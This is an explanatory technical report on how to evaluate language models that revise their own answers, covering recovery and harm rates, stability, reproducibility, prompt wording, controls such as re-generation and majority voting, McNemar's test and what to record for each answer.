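# Evaluating models that revise their answers: improvement across rounds, stability and reproducibility

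## The three questions asked of a model that revises its answers

A large language model can revise its own work. After it answers a question, a further request, for example to check the answer and correct it if necessary, produces a new version, which the model can revise again. Developers build this loop into chat assistants and coding tools in the hope that the last answer will be better than the first. Evaluating the loop means finding out whether later answers are better, whether the answers stop changing, and whether repeating the whole procedure on the same question gives the same final answer.

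### One question, four rounds, five runs

These properties are easy to confuse, so an invented example will help. A shop raises an $80 price by 25% and then takes 20% off the new price. What does the item cost now? The right answer is $80, because 80 × 1.25 = 100 and 100 × 0.8 = 80. A solver who subtracts 20% from 25% finds a rise of 5% and answers $84. One who takes the discount off the original price answers $64. Suppose a model answers this question and revises its answer three times, and an evaluator then repeats the procedure in four new conversations.

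| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | $84 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Run B | $80 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Run C | $84 | $84 | $84 | $84 |
| Run D | $80 | $84 | $80 | $84 |
| Run E | $64 | $84 | $80 | $80 |
| Right answers | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Share of runs giving the most common answer | 40% | 60% | 80% | 60% |

A *round* is one answer in a chain of revisions. Round 0 is the first answer, and round 1 is the first revision. A *run* is one execution of the procedure, from the first answer to the last revision. In a table with one row per run and one column per round, each row shows what revision does to an answer, and each column shows how far separate runs agree at the same round.

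*Consistency across rounds* is how regularly later answers are at least as good as earlier ones. Thirteen of the grid's fifteen revisions leave the answer no worse. Both exceptions are in run D, where the model twice replaces the right answer with a wrong one. Run C passes this test perfectly by repeating the same wrong answer, $84, in every round, so an evaluator has to count gains as well as losses. The *recovery rate* is the share of wrong answers that a revision makes right, here three of seven, and the *harm rate* is the share of right answers that a revision makes wrong, here two of eight.

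*Stability* is the degree to which an answer stops changing when the evaluator asks for a revision without supplying new information. A *flip* is a change of final answer from one round to the next. The grid has three flips at round 1, two at round 2 and one at round 3. Four of the runs may be settling, but the flip at round 3 is in run D, where the answer has changed at every revision and nothing suggests that it will stop.

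*Reproducibility* is the degree to which repeated runs of the same procedure give the same result. A simple measure is *run agreement*, the share of runs on one question that give its most common answer. Between round 0 and round 1, run agreement rises from 40% to 60% because three runs now give $84, but the number of right answers stays the same.

Each property can hold without the others. Five copies of run C would be perfectly stable and reproducible, but the model would never improve. If the evaluator had seen only runs B and C, every answer would have been stable, but the two runs would have disagreed in every round. Five copies of run D would agree with each other in every round, but their shared answer would never settle. Improvement without stability is easiest to see on a task with no single right answer. For example, a model that makes a program a little faster in every round improves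 by continuing to change the program.

### The same words in other papers

The research literature uses these terms to mean other things. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found that consistency has no commonly agreed definition and that some definitions contradict one another.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines consistency as behaving the same way across several runs under identical conditions, which is agreement down a column of the grid. It treats sensitivity to rewording separately, as robustness. *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Lai, Zhang and Nissim, 2025) instead uses "consistency" to mean reaching the same final answer when the worked examples in the prompt are reordered, or when the question is reworded or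 translated. Its score is the share of solutions that reach the most common answer, which is calculated the same way as run agreement but from varied prompts instead of identical ones. The score depends heavily on what is varied. All the models tested scored above 0.9 when only the order of the examples changed, and scores were lowest when the language changed.

*Consistency* can also mean holding firm under pushback. *Firm or Fickle?* (2025) takes questions that a model has answered correctly and measures whether the model keeps its answer when challenged. Because the test leaves out questions that the model first gets wrong, a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score. The word can also mean logical consistency, the absence of contradiction, which Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) call self-consistency in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*.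 If a model names a certain film as the best of 2022, it should give the same running time for "the best movie of 2022" as for that film. Lai and colleagues describe a voting method also called "self-consistency", which samples many solutions and keeps the most common answer.

"Stability" is nearly as ambiguous. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for repeated success over many samples of the same question, which belongs to the columns of the grid. Lai and colleagues use the term "reasoning stability" when they vary the input.

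From here on, this report uses "consistency" only in the phrase "consistency across rounds" and "stability" only for change along a row. It calls agreement down a column "run agreement" or, more broadly, "reproducibility". Rewording the question and arguing with the model are worthwhile experiments, but they change the model's input, so their results cannot replace either measurement. Novikova and colleagues point out that even with identical inputs, a high temperature (the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word) can make a model look more variable than it normally is.

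### Same conditions and changed conditions

Measurement science has a more settled vocabulary for repeated results. The standard reference is the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), and the definitions here come from its third edition. The underlying idea is precision, which the entry *measurement precision* defines as the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements of the same or similar objects under specified conditions. This definition doesn't refer to the true value, so five runs that all end on $84 are as precise as five that all end on $80.

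Repeatability is precision when conditions stay the same. JCGM's entry *repeatability condition of measurement* lists the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short period of time. Reproducibility is precision when conditions change, and JCGM lists different locations, operators and measuring systems. A note adds that a specification should state which conditions changed and which did not, as far as is practical.

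For language models, five runs on one afternoon with the same model version, prompt, sampling settings and provider test repeatability. If another team runs the procedure a month later with its own software or through a different provider, the comparison tests reproducibility in the strict sense. A procedure can do well on repeatability alone. For example, all five runs might give the same answer on Monday, then all five might agree on a different answer after the provider updates its system. Evaluators of language models commonly use "reproducibility" for both, and so does the broad definition given with the grid. Because the term is so broad, every reported figure needs a statement of what stayed fixed.

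The analogy with physical measurement is loose in one respect. Metrologists usually express imprecision as a standard deviation or a variance, which makes sense for lengths and weights. Many answers from a language model have no magnitude ("Paris" and "Lyon" are not some distance apart on a scale), so evaluators count matches instead. The draft fourth edition of JCGM's vocabulary expands the treatment of such nominal properties, which have a name but no magnitude, according to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026).

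The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed. It swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020, so the meaning of a badge depends on whether it dates from before or after May of that year. Under the current definitions, in ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is "reproduced" when a different team obtains it with the same experimental setup and "replicated" when that team uses a different setup. ACM's "replicated" is therefore the closer match to JCGM's "reproducibility".

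### What the model gets to see, and where it revises

Iterative self-revision became a common technique in 2023, largely through two methods. In Self-Refine, a model writes an answer, writes feedback on it and uses the feedback to improve the answer, with no further training. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) puts the method's reported gains at 5 to 40 percentage points, depending on the task. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the next attempt starts with the last few reflections in context.

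Most histories of the subject group the two methods together, but the methods do not always test the same ability. In *intrinsic revision*, the model receives no new evidence, tool result or correction. Revision with *external feedback* gives it new information, such as an error message, a search result or a grade. In the Reflexion experiment on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the software compared each answer with the reference answer and gave the model a right-or-wrong result. The programming experiments are a less obvious case of external feedback. The model wrote its own tests, but running a program against them produced information that the model did not have before.

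In the HotPotQA experiment, the model retried only the questions it had failed. It never revised a right answer, so the harm rate had to be zero and accuracy could not fall. Reflection still raised accuracy by 14 percentage points for models given the supporting text, while comparison models that retried without writing reflections solved none of the questions they had first failed. This shows that models can use a reliable signal of failure. It doesn't show what they do without one, and early tests of unaided revision often found that accuracy fell.

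In the grid, the model revises in visible rounds. It delivers an answer, the evaluator records it, and a new request follows. Javaji and colleagues used this arrangement and scored each of the twelve turns per task (rounds 0 to 11 in the terms used here). But a model can also change course within a single stretch of reasoning, before it delivers any answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by planting errors. A model wrote the first 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a solution, another model inserted a mistake, and the original model continued as though the text were all its own. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her hourly rate for overtime, and the inserted mistake changed this to 1.5. The model first worked out an overtime rate of $15, then noted that the multiplier in the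 problem was 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12.

How often this happens varies widely between models. DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B each solved 96.4% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems without interference. With errors planted in their own partial solutions, R1 still solved 89.3% and Llama 43.1%. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering. Products built on such models often hide that chain or show only a summary, so the first visible answer may already include several corrections. If accuracy stays flat from round 0 to round 3, the model may be unable to correct itself, or it may have made its corrections before round 0. An evaluator cannot distinguish these cases from the visible answers alone.

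### What a single accuracy score leaves out

In the usual benchmark, a model answers each question once, and the score is the share of right answers. For the question in the grid, this means reading one cell in the first column. Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy alone cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. A company can send tasks to a person when it knows the system has trouble with them, but it has to check everything if the failures are random.

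Models with similar accuracy on single answers can differ widely in consistency. Liu and colleagues ran models 48 times on each of a set of competition and examination problems in mathematics and estimated how often all of sixteen attempts would be right. Two models from 2024, Mistral Large and NuminaMath-72B, scored 41.6% and 40.8% on single answers but 32.9% and 14.2% on the sixteen-attempt measure. DeepSeek R1 fell from 81.1% to 69.5%, a much smaller drop than random failure would have produced. If R1 had had the same 81.1% chance on every question, it would have got all sixteen attempts right on only about 4% of them (0.811^16 ≈ 0.035). Most of its failures must therefore have fallen repeatedly on the same questions.

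A first-round score is also a poor guide to later rounds. In experiments by Javaji and colleagues, the stronger models passed the most programming tests on their first turn, as many as 90% for Claude Sonnet 4 under one of the prompts, but pass rates often fell to near zero by the fourth. On hard mathematics problems, the small model Llama 3.1 8B improved from 6.9% on the first turn to 40.5% on the twelfth. The protocol may explain some of the drop in programming, because after the first turn each model saw only its own previous output and a request to improve it, without the task description.

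## Choosing the tasks, prompts, controls and records

The drop in programming scores that Javaji and colleagues measured may come from the models or from the missing task description. Collecting more data of the same kind would not show which, so an evaluator has to deal with such problems before the first run.

### Tasks that a program can grade

The easiest tasks to evaluate have one right answer that a program can check, such as a number, an option letter or a yes or no. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) on three such benchmarks. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, GSM8K has grade-school math problems, and Corr2Cause has questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim.

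The number of possible answers affects how likely a model is to correct a wrong answer by chance. On a yes-or-no question, changing a wrong answer always gives the right one. With four options, a random switch from a wrong answer succeeds one time in three, and with an open numerical answer it almost never does. A high recovery rate on BoolQ, which uses yes-or-no questions, is therefore weaker evidence of skill than the same rate on GSM8K, which requires numerical answers.

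The questions also have to produce enough right and wrong first answers to study. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, aimed for first-answer accuracy between 20% and 85%, with at least 60 right and 60 wrong answers in the half of the data they used for tuning. Above that range, there are too few wrong answers. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, used MalAlgoQA, which has 709 four-option questions about mathematical reasoning. GPT-5-mini got 96.8% of them right at the first attempt, which left only about 23 wrong answers for it to correct.

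Results from one kind of task may not carry over to another. Tao and colleagues also asked five models to infer a reviewer's 1-to-10 rating from the text of a movie review. Revision made all five less accurate on the ratings but changed little on MalAlgoQA.

An overly strict grader can leave the measured effect of revision unchanged if it is equally strict with first and revised answers. Chen and colleagues replaced a grader that compared text with one that recognizes equivalent algebraic expressions. For one model, the new grader changed the grades on 92 of 326 problems from wrong to right. The measured effect of revision stayed the same to three decimal places because the old grader had undercounted correct answers equally before and after revision.

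### What the model sees at each round

The evaluator can show the model its last final answer, its last full response with the reasoning, or everything written so far. Zhang gave the model the question, its previous answer and an instruction. Chen and colleagues gave it the full previous response. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) kept all earlier answers in the conversation. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026), the model also predicts how a user would reply to each draft, and the next draft follows all the earlier drafts and predictions.

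Showing the model the full history is closer to a real chat, and it allows the model to return to an answer it dropped two rounds earlier. But the context grows with every round, so a change at round 3 may have causes that were absent at round 1. Showing only the last answer keeps the prompts similar across rounds, but the model can't see what else it has already tried. In either case, the prompt should include the original question.

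Keeping the conversation also makes it harder to say what caused an improvement. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), models gave practical advice and were then asked, in the same conversation, to reconsider it from the perspective of causal relationships. Better second answers could come from that cue, from the retained conversation or from having a second attempt. Giving the same cue in a new conversation would help separate these causes.

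The prompt can present the earlier response as the model's own or as someone else's. Tao and colleagues' prompt template presents it as another annotator's. The attribution may affect how readily the model changes the response, so the evaluator should choose it deliberately and keep it the same throughout.

### How to word the request

A revision request can ask for a new answer directly or ask for a critique first. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) used the direct form for school-examination questions and word games, and added a critique for harder, open-ended problems. That is reasonable within each benchmark, but a difference between the benchmarks could come from the critique step.

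The exact wording of a revision prompt matters. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known negative result on unaided revision in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. One of their prompts told the model to review its previous answer and "find problems" with it. In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) objected that this wording presupposes a mistake. At temperature zero, they compared it with a prompt that asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect and another that avoided both words. The table gives average accuracy in percent over up to six benchmarks.

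| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 74.8 |

The leading wording clearly worsened the results for three of the four models. The evidence for a real ability to self-correct is much weaker, because the best wording improved results by about one percentage point and the experiment had no error bars.

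Zhang compared five instructions on BoolQ with 11 models, holding the first answers fixed so that only the instruction differed. The "neutral" instruction leaned toward keeping the answer, since it asked the model to double-check but not to change its answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it. Two instructions pushed harder toward keeping the answer, and two pushed toward switching. Mean accuracy fell under all five, but least under the neutral one. Stronger pressure to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones. Zhang tested only one yes-or-no benchmark and gave no uncertainty intervals, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

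Tao and colleagues had a similar problem with their prompt, which asked the model to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. They repeated the movie-rating test, this time asking the models to revise only if they found a specific error. The models then revised far less often. They still lost accuracy, but less than before, so the original prompt had caused part of the loss.

The first prompt deserves as much care as the revision prompt. In one Self-Refine task, a model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them. The feedback step then pointed out the missing ones. Huang and colleagues found that revision with these prompts raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, the first answers covered 81.8%, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%.

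A low starting score is a reason to suspect the same fault. Zhang records first-answer accuracy of 21.7% for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, while Liu and colleagues report 83.6% for a Qwen2.5 model of the same size on the same benchmark. The gap is almost certainly due to differences in how the two experiments obtained the answers. Zhang's largest gain on GSM8K also began from a low score, 17.4%, so the second request may have compensated for flaws in the first.

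### Feedback, and when to stop

The evaluator next has to decide whether to give the model any information about its answer between rounds. When Tao and colleagues told models only whether their MalAlgoQA answers were right or wrong, accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher than with unaided revision. Much of the benefit came from the models keeping their right answers, which they did at least 97% of the time. They corrected between 17% and 41% of their wrong answers, while guessing at random among the three remaining options would have corrected 33%.

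*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested whether small models improved when they were told only that their previous answer was wrong and had to answer again. The gains were small and inconsistent, and some came from having fewer options left. On a yes-or-no question, for example, telling a model that its answer is wrong reveals the right one.

Feedback can also enter through the stopping rule, where it is easier to miss. Several early papers, including Reflexion, used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Huang and colleagues repeated this setup with GPT-3.5 and allowed at most two rounds. Accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They then withheld the correct answers, so the model had to decide whether to keep an answer. After two rounds, accuracy was 74.7% on GSM8K and 41.8% on CommonSenseQA.

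Labels that show which answers are wrong can raise a score substantially even if the replacements are guesses. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. A guesser could start with the same 75.8% right as GPT-3.5, use the labels to replace only its wrong answers, and never repeat an option. Two guesses among the four remaining options find the right one half the time, so the guesser would finish at 75.8 + 24.2 / 2 = 87.9%. GPT-3.5 with labels scored less than two points higher.

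These results are for models from 2023, and Zhang's data include newer models that improve their answers when they revise without help. But the design fault doesn't depend on the model. In a test of intrinsic revision, only the grader should have access to the correct answer.

### Rounds and runs

One revision is enough to estimate recovery and harm rates, but it shows almost nothing about whether answers stop changing. Huang and colleagues used two rounds. Tao and colleagues ran up to five passes on MalAlgoQA and found that revisions after the first brought almost no further gain. Zeng and colleagues compared limits of one and three revisions on math problems and found larger gains with three, but they had trained their model to revise this way.

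Models may also reason less in later rounds. *RefineBench* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became 69.7% shorter after the initial turn, and that few answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. An evaluator who sees only the final answers could not tell how thoroughly the model had rechecked its work.

A stability test needs the same number of rounds for every question, because a model that keeps its answer at round 1 might still change it at round 2. Ending a chain as soon as an answer repeats, as Chen and colleagues did, saves money and is harmless for some purposes, but it would miss these later changes.

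Evaluators can repeat the whole procedure, with a new first answer each time, to test its reproducibility, or revise one saved first answer several times to isolate the variation that revision adds. The number of repetitions depends on how much the results vary (Tao and colleagues made ten in most of their tests).

### Three controls

If the revised answers are better than the first ones, there are at least three mundane explanations, and each needs its own control.

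| Control | First answer in view? | What the model receives | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-generation | No | The original question, in a new conversation | A fresh attempt would have done as well |
| Unchanged repeat | Yes | The original question again, in the same conversation | Being asked twice was enough |
| Majority vote | No | The original question, in several new conversations | Any use of the extra calls would have helped |

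The re-generation control matters because chance alone produces corrections. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, independent fresh attempts will correct 60% of its wrong answers and spoil 40% of its right ones, and average accuracy will stay at 60%. Counting only the corrections would make this look like improvement.

Tao and colleagues ran revision and re-generation ten times each with five models. On MalAlgoQA, the two methods' scores differed by less than one percentage point for four of the models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower with revision (80.9%) than with re-generation (82.9%). They write that revision never produced a significant improvement over re-generation, but "rarely" would have been more accurate. On TISER, a set of questions about the order of events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% with revision and 53.0% with re-generation (p = 0.002), a small gain on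 250 questions.

At temperature zero, a fresh attempt will mostly reproduce the first answer, so re-generation is less informative, but repeating the question unchanged still works as a control. If the repeat changes accuracy as much as the revision request does, the wording of the request had no additional effect. Comparing the repeat with re-generation also shows the effect of having the first answer in context. The repeat is not perfectly neutral, since people often repeat a question when they dislike the answer, and a model may have learned this from its training data. *More Yap Less Meaning* uses a bare retry that also tells the model it was wrong, so that retry cannot replace the unchanged repeat.

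The majority vote controls for the number of model calls. Huang and colleagues used it to test multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and respond. On GSM8K, debate improved on a single answer from GPT-3.5, but less than voting over the same number of independent responses did. The single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Debate among three copies reached 83.2% with six responses and 83.0% with nine, while voting reached 85.3% and 88.2%.

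A fair comparison matches the compute used by each method. An answer followed by three direct revisions uses four calls, so it should be compared with a vote over four answers. Adding a critique before each revision raises the total to seven calls. Because calls can differ greatly in length, tokens are a better unit where the provider reports them.

*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that chains of successive attempts beat parallel voting at matched compute. But its winning method also changes the voting rule, giving more weight to answers the model produced with less uncertainty. On one set of 30 competition problems, this change alone raised the score of six successive chains from 50.0% to 56.7%, a difference of two problems. A comparison of revision with voting should use the same voting rule on both sides.

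Voting can also be a weak baseline. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, a vote of three is right only 35% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) cites earlier work in which more votes helped on easy questions and hurt on hard ones. Beating the vote on hard questions may therefore be weak evidence that revision helps, so the evaluator should also report the single-answer score.

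If one model revises another's answers, the reviser working alone is another baseline. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that reasoning from a second model could improve on a weaker model's majority vote, but the comparisons did not establish any advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

### When the protocol produces the result

Zhang checked two of the GSM8K experiments against their stored records. In one, OLMo-3-7B answered 533 of 1,319 questions correctly both before and after revision, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The software kept the old answer unless the model made a usable request to change it. The model explicitly chose to keep its answer in 869 cases, and the software kept it by default in another 432, about a third of the total. The final answers alone don't show whether an answer stayed the same by the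 model's choice or by the software's default.

Other records show how much a keep-or-change rule can hide. Qwen2.5-32B scored 37.1% on GSM8K under the rule, but 0.0% when Zhang instead graded the answers that the software extracted from the revisions. Neither score is a sensible measure of the model's arithmetic, and the records list 664 failed attempts at a change.

The other experiment tested Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose right answers fell slightly, from 1,220 to 1,216. In 650 cases, about half, the model's first chain of reasoning was cut off at the 1,024-token limit, as were 546 of the revised chains. The software then requested a final answer of at most eight tokens. The experiment fairly tests this token-limited procedure, but it doesn't show how the model revises reasoning it has had room to finish.

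Chen and colleagues found that such faults can reverse the apparent effect of revision. Some of their early prompts showed the answer format with a placeholder in brackets, which models sometimes copied instead of filling in. The revision request also led to long new solutions that hit the token limit before reaching an answer. Under these prompts, revision appeared to lower a small Qwen model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by 5.3 percentage points. With clearer prompts and higher token limits, revision appeared to raise the same model's MMLU accuracy by 8.0 points.

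To find out what had changed, they sorted each pair of answers by whether the software could read an answer from the first response, the revision, both or neither. The total change in accuracy is then exactly the sum of three parts:

total change = change where both answers are readable + gains from newly readable answers − losses from newly unreadable answers

The largest apparent gain was 14.5 points, for a 9-billion-parameter model on MMLU, and the first part made up only 0.8 points of it. This doesn't prove that the rest was formatting, because a model may reconsider a question and fix its format at the same time. Chen and colleagues tested this further by keeping the reasoning the model had already written and forcing the model to end with a valid option letter. The gain shrank to 5.3 points, so most of it had come from the format, but perhaps not all.

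### What to record for every answer

Most of these faults are easy to find in complete records, but a table of accuracies doesn't show them. The record of each answer, in every round, run and control, needs the following fields.

| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Question, condition, run and round, with a link to the answer under revision | Matches each revision to its starting point |
| Model version, provider, date and time | Shows which conditions stayed fixed |
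| Complete input, including history and hidden instructions | Shows what the model saw |
| Temperature, token limit and other settings | Allows an exact repeat |
| Complete output | Allows regrading if the extraction rule proves faulty |
| Extracted answer in a standard form, so that "$80" and "80.00" match | Identifies flips, votes and run agreement |
| Status: valid, missing, malformed, declined or cut off | Separates format problems from wrong answers |
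| Proposed answer, applied answer and the rule that chose between them | Reveals answers that the software kept by default |
| Grade and version of the grader | Separates changes in grading from changes in answers |
| Number of calls and tokens | Allows comparisons at equal cost |

Recording only "right" or "wrong" would lose too much information. If two of five runs are right, for example, a majority vote is wrong when the other three agree and right when they all differ. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) show in *Which Answers Agree?* that correctness labels alone generally cannot determine a vote's accuracy. On one large benchmark, adding the numbers of abstentions and answer options to these labels more than halved the range of possible accuracies.

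Invalid outputs should stay in the total and count as wrong, as they do in Zhang's recovered records, with their number reported separately. Dropping them can change the conclusion. Suppose a model gives 70 right first answers to 100 questions, 20 wrong ones and 10 that the software cannot read. After revision, every answer is readable. Seven of the ten unreadable answers become right, two wrong answers become right, and three right answers become wrong. Accuracy rises from 70% to 76%. If the evaluator drops invalid outputs, accuracy falls from 77.8% (70 of 90) to 76%. Among the 90 questions with readable answers in both rounds, the number of right answers falls by one. All three results are correct, but readers need the first and last to see that the gain came from better formatting rather than better answers.

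The same status field matters for measuring stability and agreement. A change from an unreadable output to a readable one doesn't show that the model changed its answer, so it should be counted separately from flips. Two unreadable outputs should not count as agreeing either.

It also helps to check whether a stricter or looser reading of the outputs changes the result. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), an experiment in which a model rewrites its own instructions, used strict extraction for the main score. It then repeated the analysis with a looser rule and with continuations of the outputs that had been cut off. When too many outputs are invalid, no counting rule can make the data usable. Chen and colleagues excluded any combination of model and task in which a quarter or more of either the first or the final answers were invalid. They chose this limit only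 after seeing the failures, but other evaluators can set one in advance.

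## Measuring what one revision gains and loses

With a graded answer from before and after a revision, an evaluator can sort every question into one of four groups. A right answer stays right or becomes wrong, and a wrong answer becomes right or stays wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and then revises every answer once, with this result:

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
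|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong at first | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

Revision makes 7 of the 70 right answers wrong, a harm rate (H) of 10%, and corrects 6 of the 30 wrong answers, a recovery rate (R) of 20%. The recovery rate is twice the harm rate, but accuracy still falls from 70% to 69% because there were more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones before revision.

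### How the two rates determine the change in accuracy

Let A be the accuracy of the first answers. Wrong answers make up a share 1 − A of the questions, and revision turns a share R of them right. Right answers make up a share A, and revision turns a share H of them wrong. Therefore:

change in accuracy = (1 − A)R − AH

In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.1 = −0.01. The formula is exact for any set of graded answers because it only regroups the counts of the same questions. Revision raises accuracy when A is below the break-even point, R / (R + H), and lowers it when A is above. In the example, the break-even point is 0.2 / 0.3, or 66.7%, just under the model's starting accuracy of 70%.

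Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, presents the break-even point as a rule that predicts whether challenging a model's answers will help, but calculates it from the same answers used to measure the result, so the two had to agree. For example, OLMo 2 7B started at 76.6% on a set of science questions, above its break-even point of 74.2%, and lost 1.2 points. To test the rule as a prediction, the rates used to calculate the break-even point would have to come from one set of questions and the result from another.

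Neither rate means much alone, because a model can raise its recovery rate just by changing more answers. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call R the "critique score" and 1 − H the "confidence level". They tried three revision prompts on Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over three benchmarks.

| Revision prompt | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the question again | 29.3% | 9.1% |
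| Stresses confidence in the answer | 14.6% | 3.8% |
| Asks for errors in the answer | 48.7% | 32.2% |

The prompt that asked for errors corrected by far the largest share of wrong answers, but it also made nearly a third of the right answers wrong. Yang and colleagues found that prompting could rarely increase the share of wrong answers corrected while also preserving more of the right ones.

### Testing the difference on the questions that changed

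In the example, accuracy fell by one point, which could easily be luck. The test uses only the 13 questions whose grades changed, because the other 87 don't affect the difference. If revision had no net effect, each changed question would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The split of 7 losses to 6 gains is as even as 13 questions allow, so the p-value is 1 and the data are no evidence that revision did any harm.

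This is the exact form of McNemar's test. When many questions change, an approximation is enough:

z = (gains − losses) / √(gains + losses)

A value beyond about ±2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting a small effect takes a lot of data. If the true split were 7 to 6, an evaluator would need about 1,300 changed questions for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. If 13% of answers change, that requires about 10,000 questions in total.

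Pairing each question's original and revised answers can detect a change that a comparison of overall accuracies would miss. In Zhang's counts for Llama-3.1-70B on 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, revision recovered 122 answers and lost 159, which gives z = −37 / √281 ≈ −2.2 and a p-value of about 0.03. Treating the two accuracies, 89.3% and 88.2%, as though they came from separate sets of questions would give a p-value of about 0.15, and an evaluator might then dismiss the loss.

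The test accounts for chance in the choice of questions but treats the recorded answers as fixed. At a temperature above zero, a second run would produce somewhat different counts, and measuring how much they vary requires repeated runs.

### Gains and losses across Zhang's models

Four of Zhang's results show how differently the same formula can play out.

| Model and benchmark | First accuracy | Recovered | Lost | R | H | Change in points |
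|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 381 of 1,089 | 44 of 230 | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 122 of 349 | 159 of 2,921 | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 130 of 270 | 44 of 1,049 | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 96 of 463 | 40 of 2,807 | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |

The two Llama models have the same recovery rate, but only the one with the much higher harm rate gained. Llama-3.1-8B improved despite spoiling 19.1% of its right answers because it had so few of them. Its low starting score is probably due in part to the first prompt, since Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% on the same benchmark for the closely related Llama 3 8B. Zhang's two rates would have produced a loss of 3.4 points from that higher score, instead of a gain of 25.5. The rates would surely change too, because the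 questions a model still got wrong with a better first prompt would be harder. Still, readers can learn very little about revision from a 25-point gain unless they know the starting score.

OLMo-3.1-32B had the lowest recovery rate of the four and gained anyway, because it left nearly all its right answers alone.

Across the whole collection, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 BoolQ settings, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Of the 20 BoolQ losses, 12 were smaller than one point, including one of a single question. Devstral 2, however, dropped from 91.4% to 30.5%. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would score about 50%, so unreadable output is a likelier cause than poor judgment. Some unchanged scores are also uninformative. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both scored exactly 84.77% on Corr2Cause before and after revision, most likely because each gave the same answer to every question.

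### What a fresh attempt would have gained and lost

A second, independent attempt at each question also corrects some wrong answers, but it leaves expected accuracy unchanged, even when questions differ in difficulty. If a model has probability p of answering a given question correctly, it is as likely to fail and then succeed, (1 − p)p, as to succeed and then fail, p(1 − p).

Suppose the probability p of answering correctly is 90% for half the questions and 30% for the other half. Accuracy is then 60%, and fresh attempts correct 37.5% of the wrong answers and spoil 25% of the right ones. Revision has to beat both figures. Evaluators rarely know p for each question, so they have to measure these rates with a re-generation control.

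Tao and colleagues built their study around this comparison and added human annotators. In the first pass, a person or a model answered from the task alone. In the second, they saw the task again with an earlier answer and could keep it or change it. The earlier answer came from the same annotator, another annotator of the same kind (human or model), or one of the other kind. The people were crowdworkers without special expertise, usually four or five per item.

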